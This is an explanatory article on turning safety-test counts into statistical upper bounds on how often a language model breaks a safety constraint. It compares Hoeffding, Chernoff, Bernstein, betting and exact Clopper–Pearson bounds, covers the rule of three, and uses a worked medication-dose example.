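# Bounding how often a safety constraint fails from finite samples

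## The failure probability of a safety constraint

A safety constraint is a yes-or-no rule about how an AI system behaves on a single input. One such rule is that an answer must not contain a dangerous dose of a medicine. Testers can't check the rule on every possible prompt because there are too many. Instead, they can choose a probability distribution over inputs and ask how often the system breaks the rule on inputs from that distribution. They run the system on a sample, count the failures, and use a statistical theorem to turn the count into an upper limit on the true failure rate.

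*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) applied this approach in control engineering to controllers that must work under uncertain physical conditions, where checking all conditions exactly often takes too much computation. *Lumos* (2025) applies it to language models, with specifications such as requiring that the response to a harm-eliciting prompt be safe with probability at least 0.99.

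Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of an assistant. They draw 3,000 prompts at random from one month of the assistant's traffic and have the new version answer each one once. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, then checks whether each answer breaks the rule about doses, and finds no violations.

OpenAI tests its own models in much this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after the user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, so 3,000 prompts is a small test for a large company.

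### Inputs, violations and p

Let D be the input distribution, which in the example is the month's traffic. The violation indicator V(x) equals 1 if the system breaks the constraint on input x, and 0 if it does not. The violation probability is then

p = Pr[V(x) = 1], with x drawn at random from D.

Alamo and colleagues call the same quantity the "probability of violation". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts from the same expression to define the problem of low probability estimation, where p is too small to detect by ordinary sampling.

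A failure probability is defined for a particular distribution of inputs, and the same model can have very different failure rates on different distributions. Williams and colleagues give figures for GPT-5.4 on hateful content. On prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them, GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the time. In ordinary traffic, it failed in 39 per 100,000 assistant turns, or 0.039%. The first rate is almost 150 times the second.

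The tolerance ε is the highest p that somebody is willing to accept. Statistics cannot supply it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority should fix the acceptable failure probability as an openly normative decision, and that engineers should then test against it. Aviation already works like this: a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per working hour. Levy and Perl find no comparable number in the EU AI Act, in the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, or in the Council of Europe's AI convention. (Their notation can trip up a reader, since they write δ for the acceptable failure probability. Here δ has a different job.)

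### Why there are two probabilities

The developer can't observe p directly, only a count of failures that depends on which prompts were sampled. If an assistant breaks the rule on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.90, of containing no failures. No test on a random sample can rule out an unrepresentative sample, but a tester can limit how often one misleads. The error level δ is the highest accepted chance that the procedure gives an upper limit below the true p.

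The full claim therefore has two levels:

With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, p ≤ ε.

To spell this out, let S be a sample of N inputs from D, and let U(S) be the upper limit that the tester computes from it. The theorem behind the procedure guarantees that

Pr[p ≤ U(S)] ≥ 1 − δ, with S drawn at random,

and the developer accepts the assistant if U(S) is no larger than ε.

The probability p is how often the assistant fails on a random prompt, while 1 − δ is how often the upper limit ε would be correct if testers repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples. Setting δ = 0.05 means that at most 5% of samples would produce a limit that is too low, not that the assistant may fail on 5% of prompts. A safer model has a smaller p, whatever δ the tester chose. A larger sample does not change p, but it lets the tester claim a smaller ε, a smaller δ, or both. The value 1 − δ is also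 not the probability that p ≤ ε for this particular assistant given its clean sample. Calculating that probability requires assumptions about which values of p were plausible before testing.

Williams and colleagues made a claim of this two-level kind about GPT-5.4. Before they looked at the model's production data, they predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur there at a detectable rate. With a sample of about 700,000 items and an error level (δ) of 5%, the detectable rate (ε) was 0.00286%, or roughly one item in 35,000. Their audit found no new type. The conclusion also assumes that the audit notices any type that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new types to find. No amount of sampled data can check either assumption.

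### Three meanings of "worst case"

Calling an upper limit of this kind a "worst-case guarantee" is ambiguous, because "worst case" could refer to the worst distribution, the worst input or the worst sample, and these are very different guarantees.

The bound covers the worst distribution consistent with the data. Many different assistants could have produced the developer's clean record, including one that never gives a dangerous dose, one that does so once in a million prompts, and one that does so once in 10,000. The bound requires no assumption about which of these is the real one or which prompts cause violations. It is the highest violation probability that the data do not rule out at error level δ. "Distribution" here means a possible truth behind the sample, so the bound does not cover future traffic of a kind that the developer never sampled.

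A bound on the probability of failure does not limit how severe the worst failure can be. A theorem stated by Alamo and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose a tester records a number for each sampled input, such as the dose in milligrams, and notes the largest. If the sample is big enough, then with confidence 1 − δ, the number for a new random input will exceed that maximum with probability at most some small η. The theorem does not limit the size of the excess, so if the largest dose in the sample was 400 milligrams, some rare prompt may still elicit 40,000.

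Such prompts matter more than their share of traffic. Wu and Hilton point out that rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary causes the shift, as with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A prompt that makes up a billionth of this month's traffic can add at most a billionth to p, but anyone who knows the prompt can use it every time.

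Some possible draws of 3,000 prompts miss every prompt on which a bad assistant fails, and the theory only limits the probability of such a draw to at most δ. The developer can reduce this probability to one in a million by accepting a looser limit on p or by testing more, but cannot reduce it to zero and still learn anything useful.

### Frequency and average cost

A limit on p restricts how often the safety constraint fails. Much work on training language models restricts an average instead. In Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a cost model gives each response a score that is positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless. Training must keep the average score at or below zero.

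*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses, one with cost −10 and the other with cost +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint on average cost even though the second response is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for this effect, in which very harmless responses offset harmful ones. They also observed it in a model whose average cost was already below the threshold while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make that model safer.

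The problem remains even when costs never go below zero and so cannot offset each other in this way. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, imagine a robot controller with a cost budget of 25 per episode. It incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. The mean is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. If a violation is any episode that costs more than 25, then p = 0.10, and a frequency constraint with a tolerance of 1% would rule the controller out. They also measured a real case in simulated navigation, where an established training algorithm produced policies with a mean cost of 19 on one task, but a mean of 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

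*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds on Seldonian algorithms, which return a model only if it passes a high-confidence test. The method limits the chance of returning a model whose expected cost is over the threshold. The confidence level applies to this average, not to how often the model fails, so a model can pass while offsetting high costs in some cases with low costs in others, as Peng and colleagues describe. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes the expected-cost constraint as often inadequate where tail risk matters, and instead compares the model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model.

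The violation probability p is the mean of V(x), but because V(x) is always 0 or 1, a good answer cannot offset a bad one. For the same reason, p ignores severity. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, states that constraints of this type regulate the frequency of violations, not their magnitude. Recommending slightly too much vitamin C and recommending a lethal amount of an opioid may each count as one violation. Mohandas allows for a cost that weights violations by severity, but a limit on the mean of that cost would again let good answers offset bad ones. A simpler remedy is to give severe failures their own indicator, with a much smaller tolerance.

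### Where the randomness lies

So far V has depended on the prompt alone. But most deployed language models generate text partly at random, with a setting called the temperature controlling how much, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one another. The phrase "the probability of a harmful output" may therefore mean different things in different papers.

Wu and Hilton vary only the input. They run their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so the prompt determines the output. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead fix one prompt and define p as the probability that a randomly generated answer to it is harmful. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, also study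 the answers to a single prompt, and they show why the most likely answer can mislead. They examined models after "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase particular information. The erasure seemed to work when judged by the most likely answer, but randomly sampled answers revealed most, if not all, of the information.

The failure probability can also account for randomness in both the prompt and the output. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) draws a prompt from a distribution D and then an output from the model, which gives a joint distribution over prompt-output pairs. If r(x) is the probability of a violation on prompt x, the joint violation probability is the average of r(x) over D.

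That average can be the same for very different models. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while model B fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt. Both have a joint p of 0.001. Someone who sends one harmless-looking prompt 1,000 times will almost certainly get no violations from A, but if the prompt is one that A fails on, every answer will be a violation. From B, the same person will get at least one violation with probability 0.63, whatever the prompt.

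An upper limit on the joint p also limits the share of prompts that can have a high violation rate. If the joint p is at most one in 10,000, then at most 1% of prompts have a violation rate above 1%, because otherwise the joint p would exceed 0.01 × 0.01. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the same reasoning for control systems, with one probability over states and another over random disturbances.

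Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much the output's randomness matters in practice by putting 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0 the figure was 5% to 12%, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judging model was inconsistent. Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is not enough. This is right for judging a particular prompt but too strong for estimating the joint p, because a fresh random prompt with one random answer is a fair draw from the joint distribution, provided the test uses the same temperature as deployment.

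The assistant's developer is in this joint setting. Here p is the probability that the assistant gives a dangerous dose when it answers a random prompt from the month's traffic once under the release settings.

### What the developer would like to conclude

The developer has N = 3,000 samples with no violations, sets δ = 0.05, and would like to announce with 95% confidence that its assistant will give a dangerous dose on at most a fraction ε of the prompts it receives in use. Seeing no violations does not justify ε = 0. When p is far below 1/N, the observed rate is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a p of 10⁻¹⁰ from a p of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton remark. Much larger tests also have a lowest rate they can measure, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about one in 200,000 messages for the company's own method.

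How small an ε the 3,000 prompts support is a matter of calculation. Whether the announcement is true depends on more than that, because δ covers bad luck in the draw and nothing else. The rest hangs on four assumptions:

- The draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every test prompt comes from the same distribution D, and no draw influences another. Taking 3,000 prompts from a handful of long conversations would break this.
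- The model is fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* counts the weights, the decoding procedure and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) among the things that must stay the same between test and use. Small mismatches can matter: Williams and colleagues underestimated one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, and they attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live one.
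- The grader is correct. If it overlooks dangerous doses, the bound limits the rate of violations that the grader would flag, which may be well below the rate of real ones.
- The distribution in use is the same as D. New tools, world events and the seasons all change what people ask. The sample may also leave out part of the traffic from the start, as when Williams and colleagues excluded business customers and conversations with file attachments.

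## How concentration inequalities turn counts into an upper bound

A concentration inequality limits the probability that a random sample contains far fewer violations than the true p would lead one to expect. Let n be the number of tested prompts (written N until now), K the number of violations among them, and p̂ = K/n the observed violation rate. The developer needs a margin t for which

Pr[p̂ ≤ p − t] ≤ δ.

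Then p̂ + t can serve as the upper limit U(S).

Several inequalities supply a margin. They share most of their derivation and differ mainly in how they treat the variance of the data. For 3,000 clean prompts and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on p ranges from 0.10% to 2.2%, depending on the inequality.

### Markov's inequality and the exponential trick

Markov's inequality applies to any random quantity X that is never negative. For any a > 0,

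Pr[X ≥ a] ≤ E[X]/a,

where E[X] is the mean of X. The outcomes with X ≥ a contribute at least a · Pr[X ≥ a] to the mean, and the other outcomes can't contribute less than zero. If an assistant's answers average 200 words, for example, at most a tenth of them can reach 2,000 words.

This is too weak to be much use to the developer directly. It also limits the chance of large values, and the dangerous samples are those with too few violations. Chernoff's method deals with both problems by applying Markov's inequality to e^(−sK), where s is any positive number. This quantity is large when K is small, so

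Pr[K ≤ n(p − t)] ≤ e^(sn(p − t)) · E[e^(−sK)].

Now K is the sum of the n violation indicators, which makes e^(−sK) a product of n factors. If the tests are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

E[e^(−sK)] = (1 − p + pe^(−s))ⁿ.

This is the only step in the derivation that requires independence, and it makes the bound fall exponentially as n grows. The inequality holds for every positive s, so we can choose the s that gives the smallest right-hand side.

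### Hoeffding's inequality and its inversion

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, covers any independent values between 0 and 1, whether or not they are yes-or-no indicators. It replaces the exact mean of the exponential with a simple upper limit. If V lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p, then

E[e^(−s(V − p))] ≤ e^(s²/8).

The proof in Lugosi's lecture notes *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004) first reduces the problem to values at the two ends of the range. It then treats the logarithm of the mean as a function of s. This function and its slope are both zero at s = 0, and its second derivative never exceeds 1/4, so by Taylor's theorem the function is at most (1/4)(s²/2) = s²/8. The number 1/4 is the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, and a fair coin scored 0 or 1 has exactly this variance.

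Putting this limit into Chernoff's bound gives e^(−nst + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4t. The result is

Pr[p̂ ≤ p − t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

To turn this into an upper limit on p, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Solving for n instead gives the number of tests that guarantees a chosen margin t:

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

The developer found no dangerous doses in the answers to 3,000 prompts, so p̂ = 0. Since ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of √(3.00/6,000) ≈ 0.022 on the failure rate, which is 2.2%, or about one in every 45 answers.

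The sample-size formula is common in plans for language-model evaluations. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) applies it to tests of whether a model ranks a preferred response above a rejected one. Estimating the true rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 pairs of responses, and estimating it to within two points takes 4,612. These margins are two-sided, so they use ln(2/δ) to allow for error in either direction. The one-sided figures are 600 and 3,745. Such margins are fine for a rate of 70%. For dangerous doses, a margin of 0.1 percentage points would be more useful, and it takes about 1.5 million prompts by the one-sided formula.

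Raising confidence takes far fewer extra samples than shrinking the margin, because δ enters the bound only through its logarithm. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8, which slightly more than doubles the margin at a fixed sample size.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for rare violations

A violation indicator with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 1/4 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001, which is about 250 times smaller. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin in both cases because, as Lugosi remarks, it does not use the variance.

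The Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, a cruder tool that uses only the mean and variance of K and no exponentials, shows how much this loosens the bound. It limits the probability of a clean record to (1 − p)/(1 − p + np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.63%, less than a third of Hoeffding's figure.

For yes-or-no outcomes there is no need for Hoeffding's approximation in the first place, because the formula (1 − p + pe^(−s))ⁿ is exact. Choosing the best s for that formula gives the relative-entropy form of Chernoff's bound. For any q ≤ p,

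Pr[p̂ ≤ q] ≤ e^(−n·KL(q‖p)),

where

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL(q‖p) is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities q and p. It is zero when q = p and grows as q moves away from p. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018) derives the upper-tail bound in several ways and obtains the lower-tail bound used here by swapping successes and failures.

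Inverting this bound usually takes a computer, because p appears inside the logarithms. The developer puts the observed rate in place of q and looks for the largest p at which the right-hand side is still at least δ. Any larger p would make so low a count too improbable. With no violations the calculation is easy, though. The first term of KL(0‖p) vanishes and the second is −ln(1 − p), so the bound becomes (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives

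p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%,

or about one in 1,000. That is 22 times lower than Hoeffding's limit, from the same data and the same assumptions.

An upper limit smaller than 0.0998% would break the guarantee after a clean record on 3,000 prompts. The probability of a clean record is exactly (1 − p)ⁿ, so an assistant with p just under 0.0998% passes all 3,000 prompts slightly more than 5% of the time. The relative-entropy bound therefore equals the exact Clopper–Pearson bound when there are no violations, and it is somewhat looser when there are one or more.

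Simpler versions of Chernoff's bound are less precise. Mulzer also states that Pr[K ≤ (1 − γ)np] ≤ e^(−γ²np/2) for γ between 0 and 1. This version is easy to work with by hand, but when no failures are observed it gives an upper limit of 0.20%, twice the best possible limit.

### Bernstein's inequality and estimating the variance

Bernstein's inequality covers the same general case as Hoeffding's, but keeps the variance σ² in the formula. Its proof expands the exponential as a power series. If a value is never more than 1 away from its mean, then all its higher moments (the means of its cubed deviation, its fourth power and so on) are at most σ², so the variance controls the whole series. The result is

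Pr[p̂ ≤ p − t] ≤ exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2t/3)).

Setting σ² = 1/4 and dropping the term 2t/3 in Bernstein's exponent gives Hoeffding's exponent, −2nt². When the variance is small compared with t, Bernstein's exponent is proportional to nt instead of nt², which makes the bound much tighter for small t. Lugosi explains this by the Poisson distribution, which approximates the count of many independent rare events and whose tail exponent grows at this slower rate as t increases.

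Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a version in the form of a margin, which follows from a closely related inequality of Bennett's. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The tester does not know σ², but this hardly matters for a yes-or-no constraint, because σ² = p(1 − p) is less than p. Replacing σ² with p and solving the resulting inequality gives an upper bound of 0.26% for the clean record. For other kinds of data, the mean does not determine the variance, so the tester has to estimate the variance.

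Maurer and Pontil prove that the sample variance is itself unlikely to be far too low. With confidence 1 − δ, the square root of its expected value is at most the square root of its observed value plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). They substitute this into the previous bound and split the error level equally between the two claims, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). The result is the empirical Bernstein bound:

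p ≤ p̂ + √(2Vₙ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Vₙ is the sample variance. The factor 7/3 is the 1/3 from the earlier bound plus 2 for the uncertainty about the variance. On a clean record Vₙ = 0, so only the last term remains, and the limit is 7 × 3.69/(3 × 2,999) ≈ 0.29%. This last term is essential, because a sample variance of zero doesn't show that the true variance is zero.

### From 1/√n to 1/n

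Hoeffding's margin is proportional to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many tests. When no test fails, the margins from the other bounds are proportional to 1/n (very nearly, in the relative-entropy case), so ten times as many tests are enough. If the developer tested 300,000 prompts and again found no failures, the relative-entropy limit would drop to about one in 100,000. Hoeffding's would drop to 0.22%, still more than twice the relative-entropy limit from the original 3,000 prompts.

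The main term in Bernstein's formula is √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n). If p is around 1/n, so that the tester expects about one violation, then σ² is also around 1/n. The term under the root is then around 1/n², so the main term is of order 1/n rather than 1/√n.

If p is fixed and greater than zero, the faster rate eventually ends. Violations accumulate as n grows, and once there are many more of them than ln(1/δ), which is 3 in the example, the margin again shrinks like 1/√n. As long as violations are rare, the margin is still much smaller than Hoeffding's, at about 2σ times its size.

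The following limits on p are for n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05:

| Violations found | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Relative-entropy Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23% | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 2.33% | 0.54% | 0.31% |
| 30 | 3.23% | 1.78% | 1.51% |
| 300 | 12.23% | 11.77% | 11.39% |
| 1,500 | 52.23% | 52.77% | 52.23% |

Hoeffding's inequality is only slightly loose when about half the tests fail, and it is tighter there than empirical Bernstein, whose extra terms bring no benefit at that failure rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) derives the exact sample variance at which the tighter of these two bounds changes. Adapted to the one-sided limits in the table, that calculation puts the switch at a violation rate of about 19%. The relative-entropy bound is never worse than Hoeffding's, because KL(q‖p) is always at least 2(p − q)², so convenience is the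 only reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a yes-or-no safety constraint.

### Intervals from the central limit theorem

Many published error bars for language models come from a different source. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed, which suggests the interval

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

with z ≈ 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no violations, p̂ = 0 and the interval has zero width. The developer would be reporting an upper limit of exactly 0%.

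*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this collapse as one of several failures of the method on small benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 datasets in all. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

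Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples. That is reasonable for ordinary accuracy scores but bad advice for rare violations, where the number of violations matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose the assistant's true violation probability p is one in 3,000. Then 3,000 random prompts contain no violation with probability 0.37, in which case the normal approximation gives an upper limit of zero, so a method with a nominal error level of at most 5% is wrong 37% of the time.

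Two recommended replacements for the normal approximation with yes-or-no data are the Wilson interval and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. Both came close to their nominal coverage in simulations, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. But those coverage figures are averages over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a safety guarantee has to hold at the assistant's actual failure rate p, whatever it is. For 3,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 0.090%, below the 0.0998% that a guarantee requires. If p were 0.095%, the Wilson limit would be too low in 5.8% of samples. This small excess would hardly matter when comparing two models on a benchmark, but it means that an error rate of at most 5% is no longer guaranteed.

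### What the inequalities assume

The concentration inequalities above require the tests to be independent and the values to lie in a known range. They do not assume a particular distribution, such as the normal, and they hold at every sample size for which their formulas are defined.

A violation indicator is always 0 or 1, but a quantity such as a dose in milligrams may have no upper limit. Suppose one answer in 100,000 recommends an enormous dose. A sample of 3,000 misses every such answer with probability 0.97, and if the dose has no cap, those unseen answers could make the true average arbitrarily large, so no general upper bound on the average is possible. Even with a cap, Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range, so scores from 0 to 100 have a margin 100 times as large as scores from 0 to 1. Li notes that the number of tests needed for a fixed absolute margin therefore grows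 with the square of the range.

Without independence, the product step in Chernoff's method is invalid. In the extreme case, all 3,000 prompts are copies of one random prompt, and the model always answers it the same way. If the model fails on a tenth of prompts, the test would then record no failures nine times out of ten.

Some departures from i.i.d. sampling are harmless. The tests can come from different distributions as long as they are independent. Maurer and Pontil prove their bound for this case too, where it limits the average of the different means. If the developer drew 100 prompts from each of 30 days, for instance, the bound would apply to the violation rate averaged over those days. Sampling without replacement, where the developer never picks the same logged prompt twice, makes the draws dependent, but Hoeffding showed that the bounds from Chernoff's method still hold for samples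 drawn this way from a finite collection.

### Graded costs and betting

Since p determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no indicator, a tester can use exact binomial calculations instead of general inequalities. The inequalities become necessary when the grader gives each answer a score, such as a degree of harm between 0 and 1, and the developer wants an upper bound on the average score. Many distributions of scores have the same average, so there is no single formula to invert to get the bound.

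The relative-entropy bound remains valid for such scores, but it gives the same limit as it would for yes-or-no outcomes with the same average. In an artificial case where all 3,000 answers score exactly 0.10, the relative-entropy limit on the true average is 0.1139, the same as if 300 answers had scored 1 and the rest 0. The empirical Bernstein limit is lower, at 0.1029, because it depends on how much the scores vary, and here they don't vary at all.

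Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a method that often does better still. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against m. Before each score X arrives, the gambler chooses a stake λ using only the earlier scores. The score then multiplies the gambler's money by

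1 + λ(X − m).

A negative λ is a bet that scores will tend to be lower than m, and such bets produce an upper bound. The stakes must be small enough that the gambler can never go into debt.

If m is the true average, each bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 no matter how the gambler chooses the stakes. By Markov's inequality, the probability of finishing with at least 1/δ is then at most δ. The tester therefore rules out every m against which the gambler finishes with at least 1/δ, which is 20 times the starting money when δ = 0.05. The largest remaining m is the upper limit.

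In the yes-or-no example, suppose the gambler always stakes the maximum on there being no violation. Each clean answer multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m), so after 3,000 clean answers the gambler has (1 − m)^(−3000). This reaches 20 when m is 0.0998%, which is the best possible limit. But a single violation would have bankrupted the gambler and left the tester with no useful limit. A gambler who stakes half the maximum keeps some money after a violation, but the limit after 3,000 clean answers rises to 0.20%. With the constant scores of 0.10, the half-stake strategy gives a limit of 0.1018, lower than empirical Bernstein's.

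Hoeffding's inequality fits the same framework, with wealth multiplied by e^(λ(X − m) − λ²/8) at each step. The expected value of this factor is at most 1 and usually less, so the gambler bets at unfavourable odds and takes longer to rule out a wrong m. The fair bets of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove this loss and let the stakes adapt to the variance seen so far. In their simulations, the betting intervals were about as wide as the other intervals on fair coin flips and clearly narrower on low-variance, asymmetric data. The method requires scores to lie in a known range and to have the same expected value given everything observed earlier, which is a weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling. The limit has no simple formula, so a computer has to try many values of m.

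Kotte compared three of these bounds on language-model outputs. The models extracted names, answered questions, classified texts or filled in structured records, and some of the tasks used graded losses. For 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, Kotte looked for a confidence threshold above which the model's answers had an average loss below the target, with an error level of 10%. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, empirical Bernstein 72 and a betting bound 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding's inequality sometimes succeeded where empirical Bernstein failed. Most combinations failed with all three bounds, often because the models' average loss was so far above the target that no better inequality could have helped. On one question-answering dataset, the average loss was about 80%.

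Betting strategies designed for data that arrive one at a time can waste money when the sample size is fixed, because a gambler's money may pass 1/δ and then fall below it as betting continues. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) recalculates the stake at every step from the number of rounds left and the factor by which the money still has to grow, and stops betting once the money reaches 1/δ. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, this change never widens the interval and sometimes narrows it. For the full algorithm, the ratio of the interval's width to the theoretical optimum approaches 1 as the sample grows. However, nobody knows the best possible interval for a small sample of graded scores from an unknown distribution.

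## Exact binomial bounds and the number of tests needed

For yes-or-no violations, a tester can replace the inequalities with an exact calculation. If n independent tests each produce a violation with probability p, the count K follows the binomial distribution, so

Pr[K ≤ k] = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail.

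### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson turned this formula into a confidence limit in 1934. Their upper limit, U, is the value of p at which Pr[K ≤ k], the probability of k or fewer violations in n tests, equals δ, where k is the number actually found. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives U by testing every possible value of p and rejecting those for which this probability is δ or less. Raising p lowers the probability, so the values that are not rejected run from zero up to U. Statistical software and spreadsheets can compute U directly, because it equals the (1 − δ)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

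The upper limit is below the true p only if the tester rejects the true p. This happens only when the failure count falls in the lowest part of its distribution, which has probability at most δ. The guarantee holds for every n and every p.

With 3,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, observing no violations again gives an upper limit of 0.10%. One violation gives 0.16%. Three give 0.26%, slightly below the 0.31% that the relative-entropy bound gives for the same count. Approximations to the exact limits are least reliable at such low counts. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives a closed-form approximation to the Clopper–Pearson limits. With 50 tests, its upper limit is accurate to two decimal places except when the number of violations is 0, 1, 2 or 50.

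Because K can only be a whole number, the limit is usually wrong less often than δ. The smallest limit that 3,000 tests can produce is 0.0998%, so if the assistant's true p is lower than that, the limit is never wrong. Scholz regards the extra caution as a bonus when the events are accidents or dangerous defects.

### The rule of three

For a clean record, the exact limit is the same as the relative-entropy one. Its general form is

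U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For small U this is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln(20) is 2.996, the 95% limit after n clean tests is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With one, two or three violations, the numerator is about 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8, respectively.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The 1995 paper recommends 3/n for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, so a surgeon who has done 30 operations without complications can't rule out a complication rate of 1 in 11.

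The rule limits p, not the number of violations in the next sample. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises treating three as an upper limit on a future count. If the assistant's p is 0.0998%, the next 3,000 prompts will produce three violations on average, and four or more about 35% of the time.

After n tests without a failure, some engineers avoid an estimate of zero by assuming that the next test will fail, which gives 1/(n + 1). Scholz calculates that this figure is an upper limit with only 63% confidence. For 3,000 prompts without a failure, it is 0.033%, a third of the 95% limit.

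A two-sided interval gives a higher upper limit because it divides δ between the upper and lower limits. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% for each, so the upper limit after n tests with no failures is about ln(40)/n, or 3.7/n. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses this convention and gives 0.37% for 1,000 clean cases, where the one-sided limit is 0.30%. For the developer's 3,000 prompts, the two-sided limit is 0.12%. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, so the developer can reasonably put all of δ there if they decide to do so before seeing the results.

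### How many clean tests a tolerance requires

Setting U ≤ ε and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε).

The table lists the number of tests, all without a violation, that various tolerances require.

| Tolerance ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 13,815,504 |

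Direct testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of operation, to show with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

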